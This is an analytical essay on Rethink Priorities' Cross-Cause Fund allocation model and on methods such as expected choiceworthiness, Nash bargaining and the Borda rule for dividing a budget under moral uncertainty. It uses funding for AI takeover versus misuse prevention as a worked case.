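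The risk profile determines how the model turns thousands of simulated results into one number. A risk-neutral profile takes the average. An "upside-sceptical" profile gives less weight to the most optimistic results. Results up to the 97.5th percentile get full weight, but above that the weight falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th.

The model then allocates the money in small steps. In the Cross-Cause Fund's own calculation, each step is $2 million out of an assumed $200 million. After each step, the model lowers the score of any fund that just received money to account for diminishing returns, so another fund may eventually score higher.

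Finally, the model has to combine worldviews that favour different funds. At launch, Rethink Priorities assigned credences to 14 worldviews and to nine methods of aggregating them, including maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) and Nash bargaining. It then averaged the nine resulting funding splits.

The model has since changed. By autumn 2026, Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* listed six aggregation methods instead of nine. It had also replaced the single factor for each period with two. One accounts for the chance that effects fade or the future is smaller than expected, and the other for the worry that nobody can tell whether distant effects are good or bad.

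The later version also gives separate weights to years of life saved and years of life "enabled", which are those lived by people born later. A funder unsure about the present-generation view can now set the second weight to zero without pretending to doubt her predictions. At launch, the period factors had to represent both the weight given to people born later and doubt about predictions, and Laura Duffy, one of the researchers, admitted in the launch discussion that they did not separate the two well.

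### What the published example shows

The walkthrough uses data from 31 March 2026 and begins with $10 million and a single worldview, which counts only humans, is risk-neutral, and gives effects more than 500 years away a tenth of the weight of effects in the next five years. A second worldview differs only in using the upside-sceptical profile. The funds' scores follow.

| Fund | Risk-neutral | Upside-sceptical |
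|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12×10^31 | −5.18×10^29 |
| Longview nuclear fund | 1.11×10^31 | −5.21×10^29 |
| Longview AI fund | 1.10×10^30 | −2.71×10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

Under the risk-neutral worldview, whose priorities are longtermist, biosecurity still scores about ten times as high as AI work. Its allocation of $100 million is $60 million to biosecurity, $40 million to the nuclear fund and nothing to AI. A longtermist who trusted these numbers would therefore not put AI first, let alone AI takeover.

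On the upside-sceptical worldview, all three catastrophic-risk funds are worse than doing nothing, and GiveWell gets the whole $10 million. GiveWell's score hardly changes because few of its results are far from the average.

Rethink Priorities next combines the two worldviews, with 80% credence in the sceptical one and 20% in the risk-neutral one. If each worldview's share of the money matches its credence, GiveWell gets 80% and biosecurity 20%. Under MEC, biosecurity gets everything.

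This result is more sensitive to the credences than the one in the worked case. The walkthrough says the 80% credence in the sceptical worldview makes no practical difference, because 20% of 10^31 is still vastly more than GiveWell's 20,000. That explanation leaves out the sceptical worldview's own scores for biosecurity, which are also astronomical but negative. If the credence in the risk-neutral worldview fell below about 4.4%, biosecurity's average score would be negative too, and MEC would give everything to GiveWell. In the worked case, a credence of 1 in 20,000 in longtermism is enough to put takeover first.

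The effect is much stronger for the AI fund, whose average score is about −2×10^31 at 20% credence in the risk-neutral worldview. That credence would have to exceed 96% for the fund to be better than doing nothing. Under MEC, a view about risk can therefore lead a funder to avoid AI work, just as a view about future people can lead her to favour takeover work.

Both worldviews in this example count people in the distant future, and they disagree only about how to treat very good outcomes that rarely happen. Neither represents the present-generation view, so the 80/20 split doesn't show what the model would recommend to someone with 80% credence in that view.

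### Why does the AI fund score so badly?

If the scores were proportional to Ord's estimates of existential risk, the AI fund would score about three times as high as the biosecurity fund, instead of a tenth as high. The difference must come from other factors, such as how much spending can lower each risk or how likely it is to backfire.

The upside-sceptical score is roughly the average of all but the best 2.5% of outcomes, so comparing it with the risk-neutral score shows approximately how much those best outcomes contribute. The figures below, in units of 10^30, come from that comparison.

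| Fund | Best 2.5% of outcomes | All other outcomes | Risk-neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | +11.7 | −0.5 | 11.2 |
| AI | +27.6 | −26.5 | 1.1 |

On this rough calculation, the AI fund's best outcomes are worth more than twice as much as the biosecurity fund's. But its other outcomes do about fifty times as much damage as the biosecurity fund's, which cancels nearly all the gain. The AI fund ranks lower mainly because the model assumes the fund's grants might make extinction more likely. A funder who thought neither fund could do harm would rank AI first.

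The AI fund's score is also very sensitive to its inputs, because it is a small difference between large gains and large losses. The score would fall to about zero if the gains were 4% smaller, and would match biosecurity's if the losses were 38% smaller. Nobody knows nearly that precisely how likely an AI safety grant is to backfire. The 2023 model's trouble with unstable averages is another reason to be wary of such a small difference, although the 2026 estimates use up to millions of simulations.

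Rethink Priorities emphasizes a different uncertainty. According to its *Methodology*, nobody knows how to divide total extinction risk among AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons, and small changes to that division can shift a significant part of the allocation. Its *Cross-Cause Fund* page gives the same reason for having less confidence in the split among the three catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest. This uncertainty could easily reverse the order of biosecurity and nuclear work, whose scores differ by only 1%.

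If gains and losses both grew in proportion to the risk, doubling AI's share of the risk would double the AI fund's score to 2.2×10^30, which is still only a fifth of biosecurity's original score. But if a larger risk made success more valuable without making backfiring any worse, a 37% increase in the gains would be enough to bring the AI fund level with biosecurity. Which of these applies depends on how a grant might backfire. A grant that helped a laboratory build a dangerous system sooner might do more damage if such systems were more dangerous, but one that only paid for a useless regulation would not.

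The model also leaves out some possible harms. It assumes that extra money achieves less and less, but doesn't distinguish between projects that become less likely to succeed and projects that become more likely to backfire. It also omits the harm that one organization's mistakes can do to others. Rethink Priorities thinks this may matter most for AI, where several groups try to influence policy in the same countries and one group's blunder could discredit the rest. Including these effects would presumably lower the AI fund's score further, though good work might also help other groups in ways the model doesn't count.

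### Upside scepticism and the worked case

Under the upside-sceptical profile, a good programme can count as harmful even when it is more likely to succeed than to backfire. In the worked case, spending the whole budget on preventing takeover lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points. That could mean a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a takeover and no chance of causing one, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing one and a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing one. Either way, the expected benefit is 2 million present lives and 45 billion future ones.

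Suppose each simulation records whether a takeover actually happened, as the 2023 model did with catastrophes. In the second version, every success falls in the best 0.1% of outcomes, which the upside-sceptical profile gives no weight. The failures are among the worst outcomes and keep their full weight. The programme now appears to kill about 2 million living people and prevent about 46 billion future lives from existing.

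If the takeover programme can't backfire, it scores zero, since its successes are even rarer. Misuse work scores slightly higher, the equivalent of saving about 4,000 living people, which is a thousandth of the original 4 million. It prevents a catastrophe in 1 in 200 simulations, so most of its successes fall just below the 99.9th percentile and get a tiny weight. The rare cases in which it saves the whole future all fall above that cutoff and don't count. An upside-sceptical longtermist would therefore put misuse first, while a risk-neutral longtermist would put takeover first by a factor of nine.

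This seems a poor reason to prefer misuse work. By the same reasoning, a smoke alarm would be worthless, because far fewer than 1 home in 40 will ever need one to save a life. The profile makes more sense as a response to simulations in which everything goes implausibly well, for example because someone set the speed of space settlement too high. There is no similar reason to distrust a well-supported estimate that a programme will prevent a disaster once in 200 tries.

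The later version of the model improves on this by separating the two concerns. A "sceptical profile" adjusts for distrust of extreme estimates, while a "risk profile" penalizes the chance of doing nothing or causing harm. A funder can now doubt the model's optimistic estimates without being averse to risk. But the sceptical profile can still start discounting at the 97.5th percentile, a threshold that Rethink Priorities describes as a judgement call that affects the results.

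### How far do the funds match misuse and takeover?

A funder can't rank misuse against takeover directly from these scores. Sentinel Bio works on biological catastrophes, including ones that don't involve AI, but not on other kinds of AI misuse, such as cyberattacks or a dictator using AI to seize power. Longview's fund supports AI safety in general, and some of that work may make AI harder to misuse.

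Biosecurity may also reduce the risk of AI takeover. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, said in the launch discussion that some of the ways AI could cause a disaster involve biological weapons. Stocks of protective equipment would be useful whether a person or an AI system released the pathogen. If a rogue AI would need a pandemic to overcome human resistance, part of biosecurity's score should be counted as reducing takeover risk.

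The risk-neutral score for biosecurity therefore doesn't mean that misuse work is ten times as good as takeover work. To compare the two, the researchers would have to split each fund's grants by the danger they address and estimate each part's chances of success and of backfiring. One result would be the value of r in the worked case, which is how much a dollar lowers takeover risk compared with misuse risk.

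In the model, the longtermist ranking depends on how permanent each catastrophe would be and on the chance that spending backfires. If spending to prevent takeover were likely enough to backfire, r would fall below 1/90 and misuse would rank first on both the longtermist and present-generation views.

### Where does the Cross-Cause Fund's money go?

Rethink Priorities last revised the launch split on 18 May 2026. One reader of the launch post gave the animal welfare share as 46%, which left 54% for global health and the three catastrophic-risk funds combined. Another reader put the EA Animal Welfare Fund's share at 13%. The split changes as the model does, so these figures may not apply to later donations. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round of grants distributed more than $700,000 according to the split recommended at the time.

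Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes the large share for animals to the number of animals that can plausibly suffer, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than a reduction in catastrophic risk. Animal work doesn't receive everything because some worldviews give weight to future people and because animals might matter much less.

The same page explains why AI doesn't get all the money even though so much may be at stake. Many AI projects are speculative, other charities help people who are suffering now, and even slight risk aversion or doubt about the far future favours a more varied portfolio. These reasons are sensible, but they don't explain why a risk-neutral longtermist in the walkthrough gives AI nothing. That happens because the AI fund scores lower than the other two catastrophic-risk funds.

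### Does the model take AI seriously enough?

One reader questioned spending 46% on animal welfare when AI might soon transform the world and make existing charities irrelevant. Davis replied that the model already cut the estimated value of all work outside AI by 40%, to account for the chance of extinction and the chance that AI would make other work less effective. He chose the 40% by informally asking several people who work on AI or on choosing between causes, including some at AI laboratories, and adding his own judgement. He said he would like to replace it with a formal survey.

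Davis also said that raising the cut to 90% would not send much more money to AI and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the cut also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. The March scores show why AI might gain so little. The walkthrough applies no such cut. A 40% cut would lower biosecurity's risk-neutral score from 1.12×10^31 to 6.7×10^30, still six times the AI fund's score, and even a 90% cut would leave biosecurity very slightly ahead.

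This reply shows that the 40% figure matters less than it might seem, but not that the model handles AI well. The model uses a single percentage to cover both the chance that everyone dies and the chance that a charity's methods become outdated. It also applies the same cut to biosecurity as to work on chicken cages, although biosecurity might become more valuable if AI makes pathogens easier to design. Rethink Priorities has since replaced the blanket cut with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1, and now models extinction risk separately.

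### Do distant effects decide everything?

Another reader asked whether the results depend heavily on giving any weight to effects after 500 years, and the team agreed that they can. In the March data, biosecurity would still rank above GiveWell under a risk-neutral worldview if that weight fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10^27. At 1 in 10^29 it no longer would, and nobody can have a considered opinion about which of those two weights is right.

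The Cross-Cause Fund does not depend on one such number because some of its worldviews exclude the far future. At launch, five of its 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence between them, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Including them protects near-term work when the budget is divided among worldviews or set by a bargaining procedure, but does very little under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC).

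The catastrophic-risk estimates also assume that humanity is in a "time of perils", a period of unusually high risk after which the danger falls. Without that assumption, preventing one catastrophe would save a much shorter future. Duffy acknowledged that the future may not follow this pattern. The team assumed it partly to keep the calculations manageable and partly because many people who work on these risks believe it. A shorter future would improve GiveWell's standing relative to all three catastrophic-risk funds. If it reduced the three funds' scores by the same proportion, the order of AI and biosecurity would stay the same.

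Vasco Grilo, a reader, objected that the model is inconsistent about which uncertain effects it includes. It counts effects after 500 years but leaves out how farming reforms might affect soil ants and termites, which he thinks could outweigh the benefits to hens. Duffy replied that researchers already have ways to model extinction risk and broadly agree that preventing extinction is good, whereas nobody knows whether the effects on soil animals are good or bad.

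That distinction between extinction and soil animals is fair for the goal of preventing extinction, but a funder also needs to know whether a given grant makes extinction less likely. The model's large losses suggest that this is uncertain for AI grants. Someone who leaves out soil animals because the direction of the effect is unclear might have to leave out some AI grants for the same reason.

### Can donors trust the people who chose the inputs?

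Nick Laing, another reader, argued that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, with little special interest in global health. He thought a project that requires so many subjective choices should have a more balanced team. Rethink Priorities also discloses that it has received grants from Longview and two of the organizations behind the animal funds.

Davis disputed this description of the team, saying that the project's leader had started her career in global health research. But he said he did not consider any organization in effective altruism unbiased on this question, including his own. That was why the team published its methods and assumptions, and he asked critics to identify specific inputs they thought were wrong.

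Publishing the inputs has already helped a little. When Grilo questioned an estimate of how many hens a dollar of campaigning helps, Duffy found a typo and changed the published range from 3.6–22 to 3.6–29. In the same exchange, she described the estimate's 70% reduction for diminishing returns as "a rough guess". Outsiders can check arithmetic much more easily than a guess like this, so Laing's concern about who does the guessing still partly applies.

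A funder choosing between misuse and takeover would learn most from varying the chance of backfiring and the division of extinction risk to see when the ranking changes. Rethink Priorities says it is preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis. Meanwhile, it warns donors not to treat the published split as correct to the nearest percent, because many nearby splits are probably just as defensible. It publishes a single split because a fund has to allocate every dollar.

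## How should one choose among the methods?

Even with better estimates of what each programme achieves, the funder needs a rule for combining her ethical views to settle the budget. If her credence in longtermism is 30%, five such rules divide the money in the worked case as follows.

| Method | Share for takeover | Living people saved | Future people saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory (follow the most probable view) | 0% | 4 million | 5 billion |
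| Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), with a life counting equally on both views | 100% | 2 million | 45 billion |
| MEC after variance normalization (rescaling the views to give them equal influence) | 0% | 4 million | 5 billion |
| Nash bargaining, with doing nothing as the fallback | 51% | 3 million | 25.5 billion |
| Proportional budgets | 30% | 3.4 million | 17 billion |

Wherever two methods differ, the one that saves more living people saves fewer future people, so counting lives doesn't rule any of them out.

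The methods give more similar answers at other credences. Above about 53% credence in longtermism, all of them except proportional budgets allocate everything to preventing takeover. Below 1 in 20,000, those same methods allocate everything to preventing misuse, and proportional budgets allocate almost everything to it. The choice of method therefore matters most to someone who takes longtermism seriously but thinks it is probably false.

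### What should a method do?

The funder could compare the methods by checking which desirable features each one has. She might want a method to give a view more influence when more is at stake on that view than on its rivals. She might also want it to resist fanaticism, so that a view with a tiny credence can't control the whole budget just because it implies enormous stakes. The result shouldn't change if she adds an option she would never choose, or if she divides one view into several versions that score the options identically. A method should also secure joint gains, which means it never selects an outcome when another is better on every view.

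| Method | Responds to stakes across views | Resists fanaticism | Ignores unchosen options | Ignores how she divides views | Takes joint gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | No | Yes | Yes | No | Within one decision |
| MEC, natural scale | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MEC, variance normalization | No | Yes | No | Yes | Within one decision |
| Nash bargaining | No | Usually | Yes, if the fallback is fixed | Yes | Within one decision |
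| Proportional budgets | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

MEC on the natural scale fails outright only on fanaticism, but that is the failure that troubles people most. Proportional budgets resist fanaticism well, but they can miss a programme that both views prefer to splitting the budget.

Variance normalization's 0% in the first table depends on which options are listed. The funder could also list doing nothing and backing a careless virus laboratory, which would kill 4 million living people in expectation and leave the far future unaffected. The credence in longtermism needed to put takeover first would then fall to about 24%, and takeover would get all the funding. She would never fund the laboratory, but listing it makes the difference between misuse and takeover look small on the present-generation view.

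MacAskill and colleagues partly remedy this by giving each option a size and dividing that size when the option splits into near-identical versions. With misuse, takeover and doing nothing on the list, the threshold is 38%. If two equally good research groups could do the takeover work and she lists them separately, the threshold rises to 43%. Giving each group half the size of the original option keeps it at 38%. This doesn't help with the virus laboratory, which is a new option, not a copy of an old one.

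They also consider normalizing over every conceivable option, so that the list of options would never change, but tentatively reject this, partly because nobody could work out the result.

### Which criteria conflict?

A method that responds to stakes without limit can't resist fanaticism. If the future is large enough, the method will give the whole budget to work on takeover, however small the funder's credence in longtermism. To prevent this, a method has to stop responding to higher stakes at some point, for example by capping the scores. Beckstead and Thomas showed that every theory of how to handle tiny probabilities must be reckless, timid or inconsistent in its rankings, which suggests that a cleverer formula won't remove the conflict.

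Doing without a common scale also has a drawback. A larger future multiplies all the longtermist scores by almost exactly the same factor, just as a change in that view's unit would. A method whose results don't depend on each view's unit, such as Nash bargaining, therefore can't respond to a larger future.

Other conflicts arise when views only rank the options. One natural rule is to choose any option that wins a head-to-head vote against each alternative, with votes weighted by credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject all such rules because of a theorem Hervé Moulin published in 1988. Under any voting system that always elects such a winner, a voter can get a result she likes less by voting than by abstaining. Raising one's credence in a view is like adding voters who hold it, so under these rules it can lead to a choice that is worse by that view's standards.

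In their example, Jane is a military commander who has four plans to choose from and some credence in each of five moral views. One well-known rule of this kind picks plan D. Jane then hears good arguments for a view on which D is better than B, and her credence in that view rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The rule now picks B, even though the view she has become more confident in ranks B below D.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda rule, which scores an option by how many others it beats and loses to on each view. It avoids Jane's problem, but removing one option can change its choice between the others. In another of their examples, Jason is choosing between three job applicants, and his credence is split 30/30/40 among views that rank them ABC, BCA and CAB. The Borda rule picks C. If A withdraws, it picks B, even though B and C haven't changed.

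They tentatively accept this cost, partly because they find the usual arguments against such reversals unconvincing here. In elections, for example, a rule with this flaw gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, but moral theories are not agents that could misreport their rankings. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, also objects that the Borda rule seems to turn rankings into numbers, even though a view that only ranks options doesn't supply any.

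These theorems are as certain as any other mathematics, but they only show the drawbacks of each method. The funder still has to judge which drawbacks to accept, and people's intuitions about that differ.

### Does the method matter more than the ethics?

Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, argues that the choice of method may matter more than the choice of ethical theory, particularly for someone with a little credence in many theories. He tested this with Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool on nine hypothetical projects, three each from global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. In some runs, he gave equal credence to every theory in the tool. In others, he left out Nietzscheanism or kept only the consequentialist theories.

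Given the same ethical beliefs and the same projects, some methods gave at least 75% of the money to global health, others to animal welfare, and others to catastrophic risk. When only consequentialist theories were included, adding a tenth project, on reducing the worst pest-control practices, changed the Borda rule's allocation substantially and the other methods' allocations only slightly.

The worked case partly supports him. If the funder's credence in longtermism rises from 20% to 40%, My Favourite Theory and both versions of MEC give the same answers as before. Takeover's share of the budget rises from 20% to 40% under proportional budgets, and from 30% to 73% under Nash bargaining. Switching methods, by contrast, can move the entire budget. But ethics can matter as much as method when her credence is near 50%. If it rises from 40% to 60%, My Favourite Theory and variance normalization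 both switch from misuse to takeover.

The choice of method may itself depend on one's ethics. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Davis speculates that Scanlon would refuse to use MEC because it lets many small claims of possible future people outweigh great harm to the living. Scanlon might prefer a rule that protects whichever view does worst. Someone who holds the present-generation view for similar reasons could reject MEC on the same grounds, so arguments about method may partly repeat the disagreement the method was supposed to resolve.

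In *AMA*, an online question session with Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, one of the researchers suggests that the choice of method depends on what kind of community people want to be, and whether democratic ideals should govern its decisions. This seems more relevant to a government or a large foundation than to someone giving away her own money. A government may have reason to give each view a share because citizens hold those views, even if an official acting privately would use MEC.

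### How strong is the evidence for any one method?

Davis thinks the evidence for choosing among the methods is weak. The first book-length treatment of moral uncertainty in modern philosophy appeared around 2000, so philosophers have had little time to find the flaws in each proposal. Most of the evidence consists of thought experiments in which a method gives a strange answer, and people disagree about how strange an answer must be to count against the method.

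Davis compares this with a hypothetical dispute among biologists over ten accounts of how life began. The dispute has lasted for decades, no decisive experiment is likely, and scientists have invested their careers in particular accounts. Davis thinks an outsider should put little more than 10% credence in any one account, and a biologist little more than 20%. He also argues that a persuasive philosophical case for MEC is weaker evidence than a single randomized trial in social science, and that people in effective altruism would want even the trial replicated before they trusted it.

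The comparison seems fair for methods but less so for their recommendations, because different methods can recommend the same thing for different reasons. If the funder has 20% credence in each of the five methods in the table, she can be 60% confident that takeover should get at least 30% of the budget, because three of them recommend at least that much.

One could object that Davis's own argument is philosophical and so deserves little confidence by his own standard. He answers that he objects to high confidence, not to using philosophical arguments. That answer seems sufficient, because an inconclusive argument can still show that people should be less sure.

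Davis argues that even someone confident in MEC would have too much left to decide. They would still have to choose a way of comparing theories, and whether to remove extreme scores, shrink them or leave them alone. Two of the methods in the table are versions of MEC, and one gives takeover everything while the other gives it nothing. This is a good objection for someone unsure between very different theories, but it is less worrying for a funder whose two views both count lives, since she has a good reason to use the natural scale.

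Someone with no moral uncertainty can still have a great deal of doubt about priorities. One reader of Davis's essay was certain of a form of utilitarianism that counts only pleasure and suffering, and so needed no method for combining theories. But the reader was still very unsure which charities were best, because the answer might depend on whether mites and microscopic worms in the soil have good or bad lives.

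Another reader, Lukas, questioned the analogy with science. He thinks there are no moral facts of the kind scientists look for, and that deciding whether it matters to create happy people may be more like choosing a career. It could then be reasonable to form a firm conviction on the question even if others disagree. Davis answered that career choice depends too much on personal taste to be a good model for ethics, and that people with different convictions would still need some way to combine their views. Lukas's point could help a funder who already has a conviction, but not one who is still unsure.

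Davis also denies that weak evidence makes every choice acceptable. Whatever method the funder uses, she can turn down a project that does the same work as another at twice the cost. She can't, however, use common sense to avoid the harder choices. She may know by common sense that extinction would be terrible, but not how much to spend on preventing it rather than on reducing poverty.

He takes all this as a reason to diversify but doesn't defend that conclusion at length. It needs a defence because diversifying is right according to some of the disputed methods and wrong according to others.

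### Averaging over methods

The funder could split her budget by averaging the methods' answers, as the Cross-Cause Fund does. With equal weight on all five, takeover gets

(0% + 100% + 0% + 51% + 30%) / 5 = 36%

But this figure depends on which methods she lists. The table shows what happens if she adds a sixth that closely resembles one of the others.

| Method added | Average share for takeover |
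|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| My Favourite Option (choose the option most likely to be right) | 30% |
| MEC with the most extreme 5% of credence trimmed at each end | 47% |
| Moral Marketplace (proportional shares plus trading) | 35% |

My Favourite Theory has the same problem with ethical views. She can avoid it by giving each method a credence, then dividing that credence among its variants. But she has to decide which methods are variants of one another. If she treats the two kinds of MEC as one method and gives the resulting four methods equal weight, the average falls to 33%.

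She would also have to decide which methods to leave out. A reader of Clatterbuck and colleagues argued that anyone who fully accepts that we are clueless about the far future should fund projects at random. Most people would give that method less weight than MEC, but they would need a reason for the weight they chose.

Averaging the methods' recommendations can also miss an option that is better on both ethical views. Suppose she is evenly split between My Favourite Theory, which recommends spending everything on misuse, and MEC, which recommends spending everything on takeover. Averaging their recommendations saves 3 million living people and 25 billion future people. If she can instead fund the computer-security programme, she saves 3.5 million living people and 40 billion future people. Both methods would rank the programme above the average.

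And some choices have no average. A laboratory can't release 36% of a model, although it might be able to limit who has access.

### What decides between rules for deciding?

Averaging is itself a rule, and in effect gives each method a share of the budget. If the funder doubts that this is the right way to handle uncertainty about methods, she seems to need another rule for choosing between averaging and the alternatives, and then another for choosing that rule.

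In *Should you look before you leap*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Sepielli describes what he calls the Guidance Regress Problem. He imagines asking Tim what to do when unsure about morality. Tim offers a rule, then a higher rule for when Sepielli is unsure about the first. The two rules may conflict, and it isn't clear which to follow. Sepielli wanted morality to guide action, but if every doubt requires a further rule, the guidance never seems to be complete.

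Using MEC to choose between methods can also reintroduce swamping. Suppose the funder is nearly certain that she should follow her most probable ethical view, which favors misuse work by 2 million lives. She also has a small credence in MEC, which favors takeover work by about 12 billion lives if her credence in longtermism is 30%. If she averages these differences as though they were on one scale, takeover work ranks higher once her credence in MEC is above about 1 in 6,000. Rescaling the methods to give them equal influence would prevent this, but then her answer could again depend on which options she lists.

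MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone faces an endless regress. A person may be able to be uncertain at any particular level, but that doesn't mean she can be uncertain at every level at once. Human minds are limited, and it is already hard to say what it would mean to be uncertain about how to handle uncertainty about how to handle moral uncertainty. They suggest that she go up the levels only until she reaches a rule she isn't uncertain about, and then follow it.

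On their proposal, a funder also counts as not uncertain about a rule if she has never considered it. This stops the regress, but it oddly means that she could follow a rule because she has never thought about it, then lose that guidance when she starts to reflect. They admit that their proposal gives no answer for someone who is uncertain at every level, and they leave that case aside.

Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, shows that in some circumstances the regress is harmless, because the answers at successive levels converge. For example, suppose one rule adds an option's scores on two views and divides by two, while another multiplies them and takes the square root. If the scores are 1 and 100, the rules give 50.5 and 10. Unsure which rule is right, the funder applies both to those two answers and gets about 30.3 and 22.5. Doing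 it again gives 26.4 and 26.1, and after that both are about 26.2, so she doesn't have to decide which rule is correct.

Trammell proves convergence for any finite set of acts, under conditions too weak to single out one decision theory, and says the result extends to moral uncertainty. But the result requires a numerical score for how choiceworthy each act is, given the person's uncertainty. Proportional budgets divide money instead of producing such scores, so the funder can't simply apply the result to the table. Convergence also doesn't prevent swamping. If the scores in the example were 1 and a trillion, the two rules would converge on about 54 billion.

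Another response is that some rule applies to everyone, whether or not they believe in it. MacAskill and colleagues point out that no theory can completely avoid applying to people who reject it. Even the rule "deal with moral uncertainty in whatever way you see fit" applies to people who don't believe they should do as they see fit.

Harman and Weatherson could ask why the true morality isn't the rule that applies whatever a person believes. One possible answer is that a rule for handling uncertainty is a standard of rationality, and a person can be irrational by a standard she doesn't accept, as when she contradicts herself while doubting logic. Her moral views would then be among the beliefs she has to respond to rationally. This is a plausible reason to think that rules about uncertainty, rather than ethics, apply regardless of belief, but it doesn't establish which of those rules is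 right.
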